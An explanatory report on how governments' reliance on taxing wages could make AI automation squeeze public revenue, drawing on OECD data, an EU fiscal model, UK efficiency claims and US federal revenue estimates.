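# How Dependence on Labor Taxes Could Shape State Responses to Advanced Automation

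## Why governments depend on wages

Labor taxes are taxes on pay for work. The term covers income tax on wages, payroll taxes, and social contributions, which are compulsory payments by employers and workers, set as a share of wages, that fund pensions, health care and unemployment insurance. On average across rich countries, labor taxes raise more money than taxes on spending, profits or property. Automation, the transfer of tasks from people to machines or software, could weaken this source of revenue. If firms use artificial intelligence (AI) for work they now pay people to do, income will move from employees to the owners of the machines and software. Where the law taxes those owners more lightly than employees, public revenue will then grow more slowly than the economy.

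Governments would have to respond, and their response could affect how much firms and public bodies use AI, because governments tax equipment, pay subsidies, regulate workplaces and buy software for their own offices. A government that depends on taxing wages might try to slow the adoption of AI, or it might promote adoption in the hope that a bigger economy brings in more tax.

### How wages became the main tax base

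A tax base is the income, spending or property on which a government charges a tax. Older states mostly taxed things that officials could see, such as land, houses, and goods crossing a border. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) tracks tax revenue in 14 advanced countries. Until about a century ago, their governments typically collected less than 10 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The share rose steeply during the twentieth century and levelled off near its end, at 35 to 50 percent depending on the country. Property taxes, customs duties and excises contributed nothing to this rise, which came entirely from income taxes on people and companies, payroll taxes, social contributions, and value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that each firm in a supply chain pays on the value it adds.

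In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the economist Matthew Weinzierl gives rough dates for the main steps: the creation of the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, the modern personal income tax in the early twentieth, and the spread of VAT in the second half of the twentieth.

According to Kleven and colleagues, wages are easy to tax because the government can rely on employers. A large firm needs a payroll to operate, and the government requires it to report each worker's pay and usually to withhold the tax before paying the worker. In American data they cite, people evade 56 percent of the tax due on personal income when other parties report little or none of it to the government, and less than 5 percent when other parties report most of it.

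A firm and its staff could agree to under-report wages and share the savings. Kleven and colleagues use a simple model to show why this fails in large firms. In the model, each of *N* employees has a small chance *ε* of revealing the true books, through a quarrel, a bad conscience or a slip. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. If the fine is a multiple *θ* of the evaded tax, cheating is profitable only while (1 − *ε*)^*N* is larger than *θ*/(1 + *θ*). With a 1 percent chance per employee and a fine equal to the evaded tax, cheating stops being profitable at 69 employees. Random audits in Denmark fit this pattern, with evasion falling sharply as firms get larger.

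War is the best-known alternative explanation for the rise in taxes. Britain did raise most of its extra taxes around the two world wars, but the rise was smooth in Sweden, which stayed neutral, and the many wars of earlier centuries did not produce large permanent tax systems. The long-run data still show only a correlation, since firms, incomes and voting rights all grew over the same decades. Jensen (2022), in *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, adds evidence from within countries, using household data for 100 countries and long series for the United States and Mexico. As a country develops, employment with a firm spreads from the top of the income distribution downwards, and the income level at which people start to owe income tax falls with it.

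Wages are a good tax base partly because many people know what a firm pays. Kleven and colleagues observe that firms evade corporate tax mostly through illegal shelters that only a handful of accountants understand. When a firm replaces most of its staff with software, fewer people can contradict its accounts. The model therefore implies that the firm's profits would be harder to tax than its old payroll was.

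Many countries also send contributions on wages straight to pensions and other benefits. *How AI will reshape employment taxes and public revenues* (Deloitte, 2025) calls this the classic Bismarckian model, after the German chancellor who founded social insurance in the 1880s. In these countries, a fall in total wages would reduce the pension fund's income first, even in a year when the rest of the budget looked healthy.

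### The tax mix today

The fullest comparison comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of 38 mostly rich countries. The table gives 2023 figures from its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) and combines VAT, sales taxes and excises as taxes on spending. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because the table leaves out the OECD's remaining categories.

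| | All taxes, % of GDP | Personal income tax, % of all taxes | Social contributions, % | Corporate income tax, % | Taxes on spending, % | Property taxes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 43.9 | 21.5 | 33.2 | 5.4 | 25.8 | 7.9 |
| Germany | 37.3 | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| Japan | 33.7 | 18.3 | 39.1 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| United States | 25.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
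| Denmark | 44.0 | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 28.2 | 3.9 |
| Chile | 20.6 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 25.3 | 54.2 | 6.5 |
| OECD average | 33.7 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.2 | 5.1 |

Germany and the United States each get nearly two thirds of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions, though the split between the two differs greatly. Denmark has almost no social contributions and pays for its welfare state largely out of income tax. In Chile, by contrast, more than half of tax revenue comes from taxes on spending and another quarter from taxes on company profits, so a fall in wages would reduce revenue mainly by reducing what people buy.

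People pay personal income tax on dividends, rents, business income and pensions as well as wages. The OECD (2025) separated these for 29 countries in a companion chapter. Income tax on employees' pay averaged 6.0 percent of GDP, out of 8.6 percent for all personal income tax, while tax on capital income averaged only 0.5 percent. Adding the averages for social contributions (8.8 percent of GDP) and other payroll taxes (0.5 percent) brings labor taxes to about 15 percent of GDP, or some 45 percent of all tax revenue. This sum is rough, because it mixes averages for slightly different groups of countries and leaves out the self-employed. In Denmark, income tax on wages alone raises 17.1 percent of GDP, the highest figure in the sample. Tax on pensions and benefits raises another 6.3 percent, revenue that would not shrink directly if firms cut jobs.

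Governments have come to depend more on wages over the long run. Between 1965 and 2023, social contributions rose from 4.5 to 8.8 percent of GDP on the OECD average, about half of the total increase in tax revenue. In 2024, the latest year with (preliminary) figures, average tax revenue reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP, and social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data. The OECD links this to recovering real wages and higher contributions. Within personal income tax, however, there has been a slight shift from wages toward capital income. From 2011 to 2023, the share from employees' pay fell in 19 of 29 countries, while the share from capital income rose in 18.

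### The labor share and the tax gap

The effect of automation on these revenues would depend on two quantities. The first is the labor share, the part of national income paid for work. The rest of national income is the capital share, which goes to the owners of companies, buildings, machines and software. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which uses estimates by the International Labour Organization (ILO), counts wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed people's earnings that rewards their work. The self-employed part is a rough estimate in every country, because a shopkeeper's income, for example, isn't recorded separately as pay for hours worked and return on the shop.

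The labor share of income has been falling worldwide. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reported ILO figures in which output per hour grew 58 percent between 2004 and 2024, while labor income grew 53 percent. The labor share therefore fell by about 3 percent of its starting value (1.53/1.58 ≈ 0.97). The decline was slow, and most of it came before generative AI.

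The other quantity is the tax gap between labor and capital, which is the effective tax rate on labor income minus the effective rate on capital income. An effective rate is the tax actually collected divided by the income it falls on, so it reflects exemptions, credits and evasion. *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation* (Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues, 2022) calculates both rates for 155 countries. It assigns payroll taxes and social contributions to labor, assigns corporate, property and wealth taxes to capital, and splits personal income tax between the two, with a baseline of about 15 percent going to capital. Worldwide, the rate on labor rose from 16 percent in the mid-1960s to 25 percent in the late 2010s, while the rate on capital fell from 32 percent to 26 percent. In high-income countries, the capital rate fell from 36–38 percent to about 30 percent.

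On these figures, the worldwide gap between tax rates on labor and capital has almost closed, and capital used to be taxed at a much higher rate than labor. This gives reason to doubt the assumption that governments tax labor more heavily. However, countries differ a lot, and the figures are averages over every kind of capital, including houses and old factories. For AI, the relevant rate is the one on the extra capital income that automation creates, which can be well below the average if firms deduct the cost of their equipment immediately or book their profits abroad.

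### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. The government taxes labor income at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent, so it collects 24 from labor and 8 from capital, or 32 in total. If automation cuts the labor share to 50 while output stays the same, the government collects 20 from labor and 10 from capital, and total revenue falls to 30.

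In general, if *s* is the labor share, revenue as a share of output equals the capital rate plus *s* times the gap between the labor and capital rates. With a gap of 20 percentage points, each percentage-point fall in the labor share costs the government 0.2 percent of output. If the rates were equal, a fall in the labor share would not change revenue as a share of output, even if many people lost their jobs. The example leaves out taxes on spending, which would reduce the loss to the extent that the owners of capital spend their gains.

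Automation should also make the economy larger. If output grows by 6.7 percent, to 106.7, revenue returns to 32. That is still 30 percent of output, and growth at any rate will not change this share while tax rates and the labor share stay the same.

The amount of revenue determines whether a government can keep paying for what it buys now, at today's prices. Revenue as a share of output determines whether it can keep up with costs that grow with the economy, as health care and many public services tend to. Fiscal pressure, the gap between spending and revenue that opens if tax rates stay the same, depends on which kind of spending a country has. Suppose the hypothetical government was spending 32. If its spending is fixed in real terms, growth of 6.7 percent leaves no gap. If its spending rises with output, the gap is 2 percent of output every year.

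Weinzierl makes the related point that a rising capital share need not lower the level of labor income. In the example, workers would earn 60 again if output grew by 20 percent. Revenue would then be 36, more than at the start, but it would have grown less than any spending promise linked to the size of the economy.

Tax revenue fell as a share of GDP in 13 OECD countries in 2024, but in ten of them the amount collected rose and GDP grew faster. Ireland's ratio dropped from 27.7 percent in 2010 to 21.7 percent in 2024, largely because its measured GDP jumped in 2015.

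### Two routes from labor taxes to AI

Labor taxes can affect the deployment of AI in two separate ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

Labor taxes can lead firms to automate without any new decision by a government. They create a gap, called the tax wedge, between what a worker costs and what the worker takes home, which makes machines relatively cheaper. For a single worker on the average wage, the wedge averaged 35.1 percent of labor costs across the OECD in 2025, ranging from zero in Colombia to 52.5 percent in Belgium, according to London Loves Business' *Taxes on labour continue to rise across OECD countries* (2026). If a worker costs the firm 100 and takes home 65, and software does the same job for 90, the firm saves 10 by switching, although the worker would have done the job for 65. The government loses 35 in labor taxes and gets back whatever it can collect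 from the software's seller.

The strength of this effect depends on who ultimately bears the tax. If employers pass it on through lower wages, labor costs them little more than it would without the tax, and they have little extra reason to automate. Workers may also see their contributions as savings toward a pension, which makes the wedge partly a form of pay. Machines are also taxed, except where the law allows expensing, which lets a firm deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year of purchase.

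When labor tax revenue weakens, or forecasters warn that it will, ministers change policy, but the direction of the change depends on politics. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect payroll tax revenue to fall as a share of GDP just when governments need more money for retraining and for people between jobs. They want governments to tax spending more and not to tax AI equipment for now. A government with the same forecast and a strong trade union movement might do the opposite.

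Heavy labor taxes may lead firms to automate faster and also make the government want to slow automation down, because it depends on the revenue. Firms can respond immediately, one purchase at a time, while the government has to wait for a forecast, a budget and usually a vote.

### What a government can do

In the worked example the government collects 30 and wants to spend 32. It has five ways to deal with the difference, and it can combine them.

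- It can slow deployment, by taxing automation equipment, withdrawing tax breaks for it, or restricting the use of AI in certain jobs. This keeps the labor share closer to 60 and gives up some of the growth.
- It can speed deployment, with expensing or subsidies, and count on growth to restore the amount. Growth alone will not restore the share.
- It can tax something else. Raising the rate on capital income from 20 to 24 percent brings revenue back to 32. Raising the labor rate from 40 to 44 percent would do so as well, but it would give firms a further reason to replace workers. Taxes on spending are another option. So are taxes on economic rent, which is profit above what an investor needs to make the investment worthwhile.
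- It can hold down spending, which is hardest when many people have just lost their jobs and are claiming benefits.
- It can borrow. A gap of 2 percent of output adds about 20 percent of output to public debt in ten years, before interest and growth.

The OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026) compares the tax reforms of 92 jurisdictions in 2025, when aging populations and interest on existing debt were already straining budgets. Governments used reforms to support growth and investment and took only modest steps to raise revenue, while public debt rose sharply. They might well react the same way at first to a shortfall caused by AI, but voters and ministers could then point to a particular technology, and to the firms that profit from it, as something to tax.

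## European welfare states under automation

Most European governments tax labor more heavily than capital, and they pay for health care and education out of taxes. If automation held back their revenue, voters would still want schools and hospitals. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the combined effect for the European Union (EU) and each of its 27 member countries. It finds that automation could make the EU economy 12 percent larger and still widen the deficit.

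### The budget identity

The calculation starts from an accounting identity. Every item in it is a share of value added, the value of what a country produces minus the inputs firms buy from one another, which is about a tenth smaller than GDP. Let *e* be spending on public services and *s* the labor share, and let *w*, *k* and *c* be the tax rates on labor income, capital income and private consumption. The deficit before interest payments is then

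*b* = *e* − *ws* − *k*(1 − *s*) − *c*(1 − *e*) − *o*

where *o* stands for all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. If tax rates and *o* stay the same, the deficit changes by

(1 + *c*) × (change in *e*) − (*w* − *k*) × (change in *s*).

The term with *s* is the tax-base channel, the revenue a government loses when the labor share falls. The term with *e* is the expenditure channel. When public services grow by one point of value added, the government pays for them and also loses the consumption tax on the private spending they replace.

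Bastani and colleagues take their tax rates from EU tax data and national accounts for 2023. Governments collected 37.0 percent of labor income and 19.6 percent of capital income in taxes. Public services made up 18.3 percent of value added, and the labor share was 51.9 percent.

The capital rate is well below the roughly 30 percent that Bachas and colleagues found for high-income countries, probably in part because Bastani and colleagues treat everything not paid to employees as capital income, including depreciation and all self-employed earnings. When they count two thirds of self-employed earnings as labor income, their main result for the EU barely changes, though Greece's tax gap shrinks by more than half.

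### Tasks, wages and Baumol's cost disease

The model economy has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defense, education, health and social work. Each sector's output requires many tasks, and every task accounts for the same share of the sector's costs. Machines can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Judging by how each sector's income divides between capital and labor, machines do about 54 percent of the tasks in the EU's market sector and 22 percent in its public services. Because the tasks have equal cost shares, automating another 5 percent of a sector's tasks lowers labor's share of its income by 5 percentage points.

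In the benchmark scenario, machines take over an additional 5 percentage points of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. Machines initially do these tasks for 20 percent less than workers. Bastani and colleagues present this as a scenario, not a forecast. For comparison, they cite an estimate that the corporate labor share worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012.

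Firms in the model can rent any amount of equipment at a fixed world price, and everyone who loses a task finds other work. As machines cut costs, firms compete for the fixed number of workers, and wages rise by 2.8 percent. Schools and hospitals must also pay the higher wage, although they rely more on people and gain less from the machines.

Public services become more expensive relative to market goods through Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who predicted in 1967 that city budgets would keep growing. A teacher can't teach many more children each year, but schools must still raise pay to keep up with wages in industries where output per worker is rising. A lesson therefore becomes more expensive relative to a car or a phone. In the benchmark scenario, the cost of a unit of public services rises by 1.5 percent relative to market goods.

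### Results for the EU

The effect on the budget depends on how many public services the government provides as the economy grows. Bastani and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, the government provides the services households would choose if they paid the cost themselves. In the other, it freezes services at the present number of school places, treatments and hours of care.

| Benchmark scenario, EU-27 | Services follow demand | Services frozen |
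|---|---|---|
| Tax-base channel (points of value added) | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Expenditure channel (points of value added) | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Change in fiscal pressure (points of value added) | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Growth of the economy | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth of public services | 11.3% | 0% |

The market sector produces 81.7 percent of value added and public services 18.3 percent, so the labor share falls by 0.817 × 5 + 0.183 × 2.5 ≈ 4.54 points. Multiplying this by the tax gap of 0.174 gives the tax-base figure of 0.79 for services that follow demand.

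The same loss can be shown in amounts of money. Suppose value added starts at 100, with 51.9 going to labor and 48.1 to capital, and the government collects 28.6 in taxes on these incomes. After automation, value added is 112.6 at market prices, with 53.3 going to labor and 59.3 to capital. Tax revenue rises 9 percent to 31.3, but falls from 28.6 to 27.8 percent of value added.

Cost disease adds little to public services' share of value added. When public services become 1 percent more expensive relative to private goods, households in the model want about 0.67 percent less of them relative to private goods, so relative spending on them rises by only 0.33 percent. A cost increase of 1.5 percent raises their share of value added by less than 0.1 percentage point. This estimate is probably low, because it assumes that demand for public services grows only in proportion to income. Bastani and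 colleagues point to American health spending, which has taken a growing share of income as people have become richer.

If the government freezes services, their share of value added falls by about 2 percentage points as the economy grows. That saving is larger than the loss of tax revenue, so fiscal pressure falls. But private consumption grows by 17 percent in the same scenario, so voters would have to accept the same hospitals and schools while becoming much richer. The government could instead expand services by 7.3 percent without adding to fiscal pressure.

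A rise of 0.87 points equals about 0.8 percent of GDP, or two thirds of the increase in spending on aging that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070.

### Automating public services

Automation makes public services cheaper, which helps the budget if the government holds their quantity fixed. In that case, with 5 points of automation in the market sector, fiscal pressure falls by 1.29 points if public services do not automate at all and by 1.78 points if they keep pace. If the quantity of services follows demand, more public automation makes the budget slightly worse. Fiscal pressure then rises by 0.83 points with no public automation and by 0.92 points if public services keep pace.

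This happens because the extra income goes to owners of capital, who pay tax at a lower rate than workers. Suppose a hospital replaces clerks with software. The clerks find jobs in the market sector, where the wage depends on how productive market firms are, so the country's total labor income does not change and capital owners receive all the extra output. Because the country is richer, people also want more health care, and the government provides it. Public spending therefore barely falls as a share of the economy, while revenue falls further behind spending.

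The effect is small, and its direction can change with the assumptions. If machines save 30 percent on each task instead of 20, public automation lowers fiscal pressure in seven of the 27 countries. The safer conclusion is that automating public services makes little difference to the deficit as long as the government uses the gains to expand those services.

AI that helps public employees is better for public finances than AI that replaces them. If software helps teachers prepare lessons or doctors reach a diagnosis, services become cheaper but labor's share of the sector's income does not fall. Fiscal pressure then eases whether or not services expand to meet demand.

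### Differences between countries

Fiscal pressure rises in every EU country if services expand with demand, and falls in every one if governments freeze them. The size of the change depends mostly on the tax gap.

| | Tax rate on labor, % | Tax rate on capital, % | Gap, points | Change if services follow demand | Change if services frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 38.3 | 9.2 | 29.1 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
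| Ireland | 32.4 | 10.0 | 22.4 | +1.20 | −1.28 |
| Germany | 36.0 | 18.5 | 17.5 | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| France | 39.0 | 27.4 | 11.6 | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 30.2 | 23.1 | 7.1 | +0.42 | −2.53 |
| Luxembourg | 34.5 | 27.2 | 7.3 | +0.41 | −2.02 |

Slovakia and Luxembourg tax labor at fairly similar rates, but Luxembourg taxes capital about three times as heavily, so it loses much less revenue when income moves from workers to owners. France taxes labor at a higher rate than Slovakia, but its fiscal pressure rises less than half as much because it also collects a good deal from capital. A country can depend heavily on labor taxes without being very exposed to automation, as long as it also taxes the income that replaces wages.

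Ireland ranks near the top partly because multinational companies book profits there that they earned elsewhere, which makes the Irish economy look more automated than it is.

All these results assume that a country's residents own the machines. Much of the AI that Europeans use comes from American companies, so Bastani and colleagues also calculate the benchmark scenario with foreign investors owning all the capital that automation adds. If countries tax only their own residents' capital income, fiscal pressure in the EU rises by 2.9 points, whether or not governments freeze services. The foreign owners pay no European tax on their profits and spend the money elsewhere, so governments also lose consumption tax revenue. If countries can tax profits where firms use the capital, fiscal pressure rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and 0.2 points when governments freeze them. Governments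 would therefore gain a great deal from taxing AI income before it leaves the country, which some proposals for taxes on AI output would allow.

### Cash benefits, unemployment and other omissions

The main results assume that pensions and other cash benefits, which cost EU governments 17.6 percent of value added, grow as fast as the economy. The largest omission from these results is that benefits may grow more slowly. In the benchmark scenario, the cost of benefits falls by about 2.0 points of value added if governments raise them only in line with prices, and by about 1.5 points if governments link them to wages. Either rule would more than cancel the 0.87-point rise in fiscal pressure. Pensioners would bear the cost, because their benefits would grow by at most 2.8 percent while the economy grew much more.

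The model also assumes no unemployment. A worker whose job disappears immediately finds another at the going wage, pays the same tax rate and claims no benefits. Bastani and colleagues say their results probably understate fiscal pressure for this reason. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues allow for displaced workers in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, which simulates an average OECD country over ten years in six scenarios. Total tax revenue is roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and falls by up to 15 percent under the least favorable. After the cost of supporting displaced workers, the budget loses up to 28 percent. These scenarios are illustrations, not predictions, and their results depend heavily on whether people find new work.

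The results also depend on the supply of equipment. If firms could not obtain more machines, displaced workers would compete for the remaining tasks and wages would fall by 9 to 10 percent instead of rising. Fiscal pressure would still rise by 0.47 points if services followed demand, but would fall by 0.34 points if the government froze them. Bastani and colleagues treat the pace of automation as given, so their model cannot show whether high labor taxes make firms automate sooner.

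### Savings from AI in British government

Budget strain gives a government a reason to use AI in its own offices, as long as it keeps the savings instead of spending them on more services. The United Kingdom has given an unusually detailed account of its attempt to do this. In the financial year 2025-26, its day-to-day spending exceeded its revenue by 1.5 percent of GDP (HM Treasury, 2026).

In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitizing public services could bring gains of more than £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 percent of public spending. According to a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), about £36 billion would come from automating routine tasks, £6 billion from reducing fraud and £4 billion from moving services online. Officials had scaled the estimate up from a study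 of the civil service to the whole public sector, and they did not yet know how much investment the savings would require. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether official budget forecasts included the money, the Treasury's answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, described it as a long-term potential benefit.

The UK Treasury's spending targets include annual efficiency gains of almost £14 billion by 2028-29, which departments promised in June 2025. The November 2025 budget added £2.8 billion of savings for 2028-29 and £5 billion by 2030-31, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Expenditure* (2026). All 17 main departments planned to save on staff, and most expected digital and AI tools to provide part of the saving, according to *Government workforce planning* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the independent body that audits public spending for Parliament. The report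 also cites a senior Treasury official who told members of Parliament in February 2026 that AI could deliver the same policy advice "with a slightly smaller workforce".

The Treasury demanded savings, and departments named AI as a way to find them. This is reasonable evidence that fiscal pressure steers departments toward AI. It is weaker evidence that the pressure sped up adoption, because ministers also promoted AI as a way to improve services, and nobody can observe the same departments without a savings target.

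The NAO found that the departments' published plans do not explain how they calculated their expected staff savings. At the end of 2025 the civil service employed 555,000 people, the most since 2006. The tax authority alone added 4,570 staff during the year as it expanded its tax compliance work. Fiscal pressure can lead a government to hire as well as automate, because tax inspectors bring in revenue.

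Saving staff time often doesn't reduce spending. A London study led by Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital, tested software that takes notes during consultations. Doctors spent 51.7 percent less time on paperwork and treated 13.4 percent more patients per shift. Extrapolating from this, the government's health plan estimates that England could treat 9,259 more emergency patients a day. This is a service following demand, in the terms of the model by Bastani and colleagues. Patients gain, but the health budget doesn't shrink. The National Audit Office says that employment contracts, concern for staff wellbeing and how people choose to use spare time also limit how far government departments can turn saved hours into smaller budgets.

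The first official results came in October 2026. According to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026), departments saved £16 billion in 2025-26. They classed £9.2 billion of this as efficiencies, meaning the same output for less money or more output for the same money. Technology and digital transformation accounted for £366 million, or 4 percent of the efficiencies and less than 1 percent of the £45 billion claim. Some of the named examples had little to do with AI, such as the £26 million the tax authority saved by retiring old computer systems and cutting software licenses.

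The comparison with £45 billion is rough because departments can record digital changes under other headings, and about £1.9 billion of gains in the English health service have no category. The £45 billion also covers the whole public sector over an unspecified period. The NAO has not audited the figures, and the Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026) calls on the finance minister to publish more detail about where the savings came from.

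MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee have been blunter. Their report *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists the £45 billion figure as an example of hype that confuses and demoralizes civil servants, and finds no measurable plan behind it. The public sector already spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology. According to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government told the committee that its financial systems do not allow it to publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation. Without those figures, nobody outside government can work out whether the savings exceed the cost across the public sector.

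Even so, the auditors want more automation. Gareth Davies, the head of the NAO, said in February 2026 that planned savings had too often failed to materialize (Markson, *Government efficiency plans could be more ambitious, says NAO boss*). He also argued that new technology should let departments save well over the 5 percent they had promised. The NAO has since asked the Treasury to tell departments how to calculate and report savings on staff from digital tools, in time for the next round of spending decisions in 2027.

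## The US federal budget if AI replaces workers

The British government expects AI to make its own offices cheaper to run, while American officials hope it will make the whole economy grow fast enough to bring the national debt under control. The US federal government spent $1.99 trillion more than it collected in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, and its debt stood above $40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

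Economists published several estimates in 2026 of how AI would affect the federal budget. Some warn that federal revenue is highly vulnerable, while others doubt that it would fall at all. They disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

### How much revenue comes from wages

The federal government has no general sales tax or property tax, so it relies on taxing wages more than American governments as a whole do. The table uses figures from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares nonpartisan forecasts for Congress.

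| | 2025, $ billion | % of revenue, 2025 | % of GDP, 2025 | % of GDP, 2036 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,656 | 50.7 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33.4 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Corporate income taxes | 452 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Customs duties | 195 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Other | 183 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All revenue | 5,235 | 100 | 17.2 | 17.8 |

Estimates of the share of this revenue that comes from taxing labor range from two-thirds to 84 percent. The highest estimate appears in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), from the research institute RAND. It adds all individual income taxes to payroll taxes for 2024, so it counts taxes on dividends, capital gains and business profits as taxes on wages.

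Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. In 2023, the year behind this estimate, income taxes made up 49 percent of revenue and payroll taxes 36 percent, according to Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank* (2026). Those shares total 85 percent, so the estimate must exclude about a fifth of the income tax. A later RAND brief, Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), counts only about two-thirds of federal revenue as labor taxes, which on the 2025 figures means excluding about a third of the income tax. Part of the difference probably comes from how the estimates treat people who own the firm they work in, such as law partners, whose profits are partly pay.

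The lower figures better reflect the revenue that AI puts at risk, but even two-thirds overstates the possible loss because the government also taxes the capital income that replaces wages.

The loss also depends on the share of national income that workers now receive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the American labor share at 60 percent at the start of its scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2030.

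### Four analyses

Price and Suresh study what happens to revenue when AI takes over existing jobs. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimate revenue in 2030 if AI also speeds up growth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, focus on the federal debt over the next 30 years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants businesses to adopt AI widely, published a short reply to these concerns, *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*.

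| | Scenario | What they measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and Suresh | AI replaces 10 percent of workers, or all of them | Federal revenue | Tax on higher profits does not make up for lost labor taxes |
| Iselin and Nunn | GDP grows 3.3 percent a year and the labor share falls | Revenue in 2030 | Up by as much as $216 billion |
| Dynan and colleagues | 30 years of faster growth, with four patterns of jobs and income | Debt as a share of GDP | 39 to 49 points lower than forecast |
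| ITIF | The labor share falls while GDP grows at its past rate | Revenue in dollars | Falls only if the labor share drops about 5 points in a year |

### When software takes over a well-paid job

Price and Suresh build four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether the sellers of AI charge a monopoly price or only what the software costs to run. They apply this framework to a transition in which AI replaces 10 percent of the workforce and to a hypothetical economy in which it replaces every worker.

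The price of AI determines who gets the money that used to be a salary. Suppose an insurance company pays an analyst $200,000 a year, and software becomes able to do the work. If one firm controls the software, it can charge almost $200,000 a year, and most of the salary becomes that firm's profit. The federal tax rate on corporate profit is 21 percent, while the top income tax rate on salaries is 37 percent. Price and Suresh conclude that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor.

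If many firms sell equally good software, competition pushes the price down toward the running cost, say $5,000. The other $195,000 then reaches the insurer's customers as lower premiums instead of becoming salary or profit. The government gets some of the tax back if the customers spend their savings on things other people are paid to make. If they don't, and prices fall across the economy, GDP in dollars can shrink even though the country produces as much as before. Tax revenue then shrinks too, but the government still owes its lenders the same number of dollars. This is why Price and Suresh want the government to be ready to support demand, though cautiously, since this could add to the debt.

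Cheap AI may therefore be worse for revenue than expensive AI, and it is also the kind that firms would presumably adopt fastest.

The effect on the budget also depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs. Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession even if these workers find jobs at similar pay. If the workers find none, households spend less, other businesses suffer, and states lose revenue too.

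The size of the loss also depends on who loses work. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hit hardest. The income tax takes a larger share of high salaries, so losing one $400,000 job costs the federal government more than losing eight $50,000 jobs.

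RAND's proposed remedies would partly slow the replacement of workers. Wenger recommends tax changes that raise the demand for labor and new revenue that does not depend on wages. Price and Suresh would rely more on corporate and excise taxes and stop firms from avoiding tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. They also raise the possibility of regulation, special taxes or even nationalization if AI brings windfall profits to a few firms.

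### Growth against a falling labor share

ITIF responds to these warnings by calculating how far labor's share of income would have to fall for tax revenue to drop despite economic growth. The calculation starts with about $4.7 trillion in tax revenue, a 17 percent tax rate on labor income, and a labor share of 57 percent, its 2023 level. If the labor share stays the same, a year's growth raises revenue to about $4.9 trillion. For revenue to drop below $4.7 trillion, the labor share would have to fall to about 52 percent within that year. For revenue to stay below that level, the labor share would have to fall to about 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth.

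A short formula gives nearly the same results. Let *t* be tax revenue as a share of GDP, *w* the tax rate on labor income, and *g* the growth of GDP since the start. If the labor share has fallen by *x*, revenue in dollars is lower than at the start only if

*x* > (*t*/*w*) × *g*/(1 + *g*)

ITIF's figures for *t* and *w* are both about 17 percent, so they cancel out. Its numbers imply growth of roughly 4.5 percent a year, which gives a threshold of 4.3 percentage points after one year and about 36 points after ten. ITIF reports that the labor share fell by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

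The arithmetic is sound, and it assumes no tax on the income that moves from workers to owners, which works against ITIF's case. But the 17 percent tax rate on labor income looks low. If two-thirds of federal revenue comes from labor, the rate is closer to 20 percent, and the first-year threshold drops to about 3.7 points. The 4.5 percent growth rate must also include inflation, since CBO expects real growth of only 1.8 percent a year, and inflation raises the government's costs as well as its revenue.

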